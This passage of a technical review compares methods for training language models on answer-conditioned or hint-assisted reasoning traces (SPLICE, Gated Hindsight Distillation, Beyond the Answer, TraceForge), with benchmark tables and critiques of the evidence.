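The cleaned SPLICE traces beat unedited ones on both tests. Their advantage over unaided successes is clear on AIME but uncertain for proofs, where the difference of 0.11 has a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.23. Cleaning removed only 121 traces, mostly ones that a model had shortened to save space, but it accounts for 2.9 of the 3.8 points gained on AIME over the unedited traces.

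The unequal sizes make it hard to say what the hints contributed. The set of unaided successes is less than two-fifths the size of the cleaned SPLICE set and contains none of the problems the demonstrator failed. The student trained on SPLICE traces may have done better partly because it saw more problems and harder ones. The set of successes came from a single attempt at each problem, although Mahdavi and colleagues argue that it could not be enlarged. Thought bootstrapping would make several attempts, and some of the failed problems would probably yield a blind trace on a later one. A fairer comparison would use the tutor's share of the compute for extra blind attempts and apply SPLICE only to problems that still had no trace.

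The students' own writing gives some evidence that hints can teach more than a habit of asserting things. Without any tutor, the student trained on the cleaned SPLICE traces wrote hint-like passages in 30.5% of its proof attempts, while students trained without hints never wrote them. In the paragraphs after such a passage, the student's next-token predictions were very uncertain about ten times as often as in its ordinary text, so it seems to explore there instead of rushing to a conclusion. But this behaviour may not explain the higher scores, because attempts with such passages scored only 0.16 higher than attempts without them on the same problem.

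Too much help did seem to cause problems. Mahdavi and colleagues removed a further 219 traces in which the tutor had reached the most detailed level without any progress. Accuracy barely changed, but the student finished 927 of its 1,440 proof attempts unaided, up from 820, and fewer of the rest fell into repetition.

### Showing the result of an action

For screen agents, the hint can be the next screenshot in a recording, which shows what the recorded action did without stating the action. Gated Hindsight Distillation, the method in *The Next Screenshot Knows*, gives this screenshot to a teacher that scores the student's own responses. The teacher is the same model as the student, so the screenshot is its only advantage.

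The student learns from the teacher only where its own action was wrong and the teacher's matches the recording. To find the teacher's action, the method takes the teacher's most probable token at each position in the student's response and reads an action from the resulting sequence. A click matches if it differs from the recorded position by at most 2% of the screen's width and height. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues on all responses.

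The researchers varied what the teacher saw while training an 8-billion-parameter agent, and measured success on AndroidWorld's phone tasks.

| What the teacher saw besides the current screen and history | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent before this training | 59.1% |
| No teacher, reinforcement learning only | 61.4% |
| Recorded action | 58.6% |
| Recorded action and its reasoning | 60.3% |
| Recorded action, its reasoning and the next screenshot | 64.7% |
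| Next screenshot only | 66.5% |

Showing the teacher the recorded action was no better than having no teacher. One likely reason is that a teacher with the action in its prompt can pass the check by copying it. A teacher that sees only the next screenshot has to work out which action led there, so a match with the recording is evidence that it understood the step. The researchers add that some recorded steps are redundant, and a teacher that sees only the next screenshot has no reason to choose them, while one that sees the action can simply copy them.

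Although the student never sees the next screenshot in use, it can still learn what that screenshot shows about how the application behaves. In the GIMP example, the next screenshot shows that Scale Image opens a dialog with a width field. That remains true in every later GIMP task, so the student can remember it, whereas a bare click position is useful only for one screen. The benefit should therefore be largest in applications that behave like those in the recordings, though the experiments do not test this directly.

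The researchers ran controls with a 7-billion-parameter agent to separate the screenshot's effect from that of the rest of the method. Reinforcement learning alone reached 47.1% on AndroidWorld. Adding the check and a teacher without extra information gave 47.8%, and drawing more responses to find usable ones gave 49.6%. Adding the screenshot raised this to 52.7%. Training the student to imitate a corrected response written by the teacher, as in STaR, gave worse results with every kind of extra information tested.

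### Repairing the student's own attempt

A pipeline can also limit the answer's influence by making the writer start from the student's own attempt. *Beyond the Answer* does this for questions that require the student to connect facts from several supplied passages. The student makes four attempts at each question, and the pipeline selects one, preferring those with the right answer. A second model then edits it. If the attempt was right, the editor uses the passages to improve its reasoning, without being given the verified answer separately. If every attempt was wrong, the editor also receives the verified answer and repairs the reasoning.

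A frozen copy of the student then reads the question, the passages and each candidate trace. The pipeline keeps the traces that lead this copy to the verified answer, then chooses the one that makes that answer most probable. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers after training Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, one collection of such questions. Training did not include the other two collections.

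| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| STaR | 51.0% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Student's best attempts, unedited | 55.2% | 57.7% | 55.0% |
| Full method | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% |
| Full method without repairs | 57.7% | 62.6% | 57.6% |
| Full method, editor not shown the attempt | 55.4% | 48.3% | 57.0% |

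With the repairs turned off, scores fell six points on each of the unfamiliar collections and less than one point on the familiar one. The repaired traces came from an editor that saw the answer, yet they helped most where they should do harm if the overfitting argument is right. This is strong evidence against banning every answer-conditioned trace.

In the last row, the editor had the same access to answers as in the full method but wrote each trace from scratch, and accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA dropped by 20 points, to below that of the untrained model. The student's attempt may help by keeping the editor close to steps the student can already take. Goncharov and colleagues, who continued failed attempts instead of editing them, found a much smaller benefit.

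Reading questions suit this kind of repair because the supporting facts are in the passages, so an editor can check a doubtful step against the text. There is no comparable way to check whether the motive given for a step in a proof was invented. The final selection in effect checks how well a trace supports the answer, so it could also favour traces that leak the answer.

### Training the writer to suit the student

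*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* trains the writer itself, rewarding explanations that help a student predict the known answer. On its own, this reward would have the same weakness as the selection rule above, so it needs to be balanced by a preference for steps the student might have written without the answer.

Training the writer to match the style of real reasoning may help offset the effect of seeing the answer. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a writer on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max. The writer received each conversation, including the final answer, and learned to restore the reasoning that the original model had produced before answering. The writer trained by Zhou and colleagues similarly learned from real reasoning with the answer in view. In *TraceForge*, a second model, the critic, also learned to distinguish restored traces from real ones, and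 the writer learned to fool it over five rounds of training.

Wang then used the writer to supply reasoning for answers from other companies' models. Wang trained the student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on 5,000 steps of programming work and tested it on two sets of short Python tasks.

| Reasoning | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's own | Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| TraceForge | Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
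| An earlier answer-conditioned method | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| TraceForge | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.2% | 60.1% |

With the same answers, the answer-conditioned traces did better than the original reasoning of a much stronger model. Wang suspects that the student learns more easily from a familiar style. In the lower rows, two writers given the same answers also produced students of very different quality.

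But the comparison with Fable 5 is weak evidence. Each result comes from one training run, and the HumanEval+ score of the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and then rose to 64.6% as training continued. That student was ahead by ten points at one of the five checkpoints. Wang also writes that the strongest closed models reveal at most a short summary of their reasoning, but doesn't explain how the public dataset got Fable 5's full traces. If the dataset held summaries, the original reasoning was at a disadvantage. The paper also advertises an interface that supplies these traces.

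The students in these experiments may also have had less long-reasoning ability for the training to damage. Wang started from a base model. Mahdavi and colleagues started from a model without special training in long reasoning, and they cite research in which teachers with privileged information helped models of that kind but reduced the accuracy of dedicated reasoning models on competition problems by up to 17%. The students that got worse when Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues trained them on answer-conditioned traces could already reason at length. *Beyond the Answer* did improve one of the same models, Qwen3-8B, but on questions that require connecting a few stated facts, where a student has less need to search, express doubt and backtrack.
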